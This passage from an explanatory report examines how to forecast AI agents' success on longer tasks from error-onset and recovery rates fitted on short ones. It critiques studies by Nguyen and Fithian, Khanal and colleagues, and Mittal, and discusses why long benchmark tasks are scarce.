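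The relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI can also change with task length. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A curve fitted only to tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would have badly overestimated how well the same systems would do on longer ones.

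Per-step rates avoid the conversion to human time and measure how often errors start separately from how often agents recover. A success curve in human time reflects only the combined effect of the two.

### Checking a forecast on longer tasks

The best test of a forecast is to make it before running the longer tasks. The steps are:

1. Fit the model to short tasks, for example those of up to 25 units.
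2. Freeze everything, including the labelling protocol, the labeller's error rates and the spread between tasks.
3. Predict success on unused tasks at several greater lengths, such as 50 and 100 units.
4. Run those tasks and compare the predicted and observed success rates separately at each length.

A forecast is *calibrated* if tasks with a predicted success rate of 30% succeed about 30% of the time. Calibration needs to be checked separately at different task lengths, because predictions that are too high for long tasks and too low for medium ones can still match the overall average. Two forecasts can be compared using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Matching the pass rate on the short tasks is no evidence for the forecast, since any chain fitted to those tasks reproduces their pass rate.

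Suppose the invented agent succeeds on only 5% of tasks with 100 units instead of the predicted 13%. Its onset rate may have risen from 0.06 to 0.09, or its recovery rate may have fallen from 0.20 to 0.10. Either change raises the fatal rate to 0.03 and gives the same success rate, so finding the cause requires labelled traces:

| Possible cause | What to look for in the traces |
|---|---|
| Onset drift | More errors per on-track step as the run goes on |
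| Recovery drift | The expected number of errors, but longer spells and fewer recoveries |
| New types of error | Errors that short tasks did not contain, such as forgetting an early instruction |
| Different work | Rates that differ from the forecast in the very first steps |

If the rates in the first 25 steps of the long runs match those on short tasks and get worse only later, something changes during the run. The cause could be self-conditioning, or the scaffold may have started to summarise old steps to save space. If the rates already differ in those first 25 steps, the long tasks are a different kind of work and the forecast started from the wrong rates.

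Rahman and colleagues expect recovery to be the main problem. They argue that agents make mistakes no more often on long tasks than on short ones, but rarely catch or reverse an early mistake. This could be recovery drift, or it could simply be an effect of length, because an agent that makes irreparable errors at a constant rate is more likely to have made one by step 200 than by step 25. Comparing per-step recovery rates across task lengths would distinguish the two explanations.

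### What existing studies have tested

A brief search found no study that estimates error onset and recovery rates from agents' traces on short tasks and then tests the fitted model on longer tasks without refitting it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested its chains on held-out simulated traces, but not on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on held-out families of tasks, but did not separate them by length.

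The nearest equivalent, by Khanal and colleagues, uses only pass rates. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in four groups, ranging from under 5 minutes of human time to over two hours. They report that success falls faster with task length than it would if the failure rate per step were constant. For example, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would solve 0.758⁴ = 33% of tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22.2% of the group lasting 30 to 120 minutes.

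Their full results don't support this conclusion. In the same calculation for all ten models, only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse than predicted, and the other eight did better. The factor of four is also too low if length means human time, because tasks of at least 30 minutes are at least six times as long as tasks of at most 5 minutes. With a factor of six, all ten models did better than predicted. Differences in difficulty between tasks could easily produce this pattern.

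Khanal and colleagues also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on the longest ones. They see this as a sign that one error leads to another, but the first subtask of a long task may just be harder. Every task has only three to six subtasks, so a two-hour task probably has much larger subtasks than a short task, rather than more subtasks of the same size.

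Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, comes closer to varying length alone. In one of the tests, an agent has to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. Here are the success rates of three of the nine models, with a prediction for 16 links that squares the success rate at 8:

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links, predicted | 16 links, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
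| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 45% | 0% |

A constant rate clearly doesn't fit the results for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. One possible reason is that output the scaffold couldn't interpret as an action, which appeared in 21% of runs across the study, became more common in longer tasks. The results are noisy, though. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 links (33%) than with 4 (7%).

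Some of Mittal's other evidence is weaker. Accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal attributes to a rising hazard. But if agents rarely repair their errors, the share of wrong steps will grow even when new errors start at a constant rate, because more runs are already in error by the later steps. The study's projections for other benchmarks also contradict its formula. With the stated reliability of 0.61 per step, the formula gives a success rate of 0.61⁸ = 2% after 8 steps, but the study's projection is 42%.

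In three other families of tasks, success fell faster with task length when the scaffold shortened the agent's context. Each doubling of length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, compared with 0.44 when the agent kept its full history. If a scaffold shortens the context only in long runs, the agent could therefore do much worse in them than its short runs suggest.

### Why suitable long tasks are scarce

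Long tasks take a lot of work to build and time. The longest in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR usually has about four engineers attempt each task, so timing a single 30-hour task can take around 120 hours of skilled work. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that METR can easily extend the suite to longer tasks. If it does, they see no reason to expect the present relation between human time and difficulty to continue.

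Testing step rates doesn't require data on how long the tasks take humans, but it does require enough runs that reach the later steps. If the invented agent attempts 300 tasks of 200 units, only about five runs will succeed and about 40 will get past the halfway point. The success rate would be too imprecise to distinguish a fatal rate of 0.02 from one of 0.025, and there would be little data on the later steps, where drift is most likely. Tasks two to four times as long as the original ones are a better first test, because enough runs still succeed.

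To study later steps, experimenters can start some runs from a correct, half-finished state. This provides more data on the second half of a task, but the agent begins without its own history of errors and repairs, so the results may look too good. Experimenters can also join short tasks together. If the invented agent has to complete four tasks of 25 units in one run, constant rates predict a success rate of 0.60⁴ = 13%. A much lower result would suggest that the length of the run or the accumulated context hurts performance, because the tasks themselves are the same. However, joined tasks don't reproduce the delayed effects of mistakes in real projects, where a poor decision on the first day may cause no trouble until the fifth.
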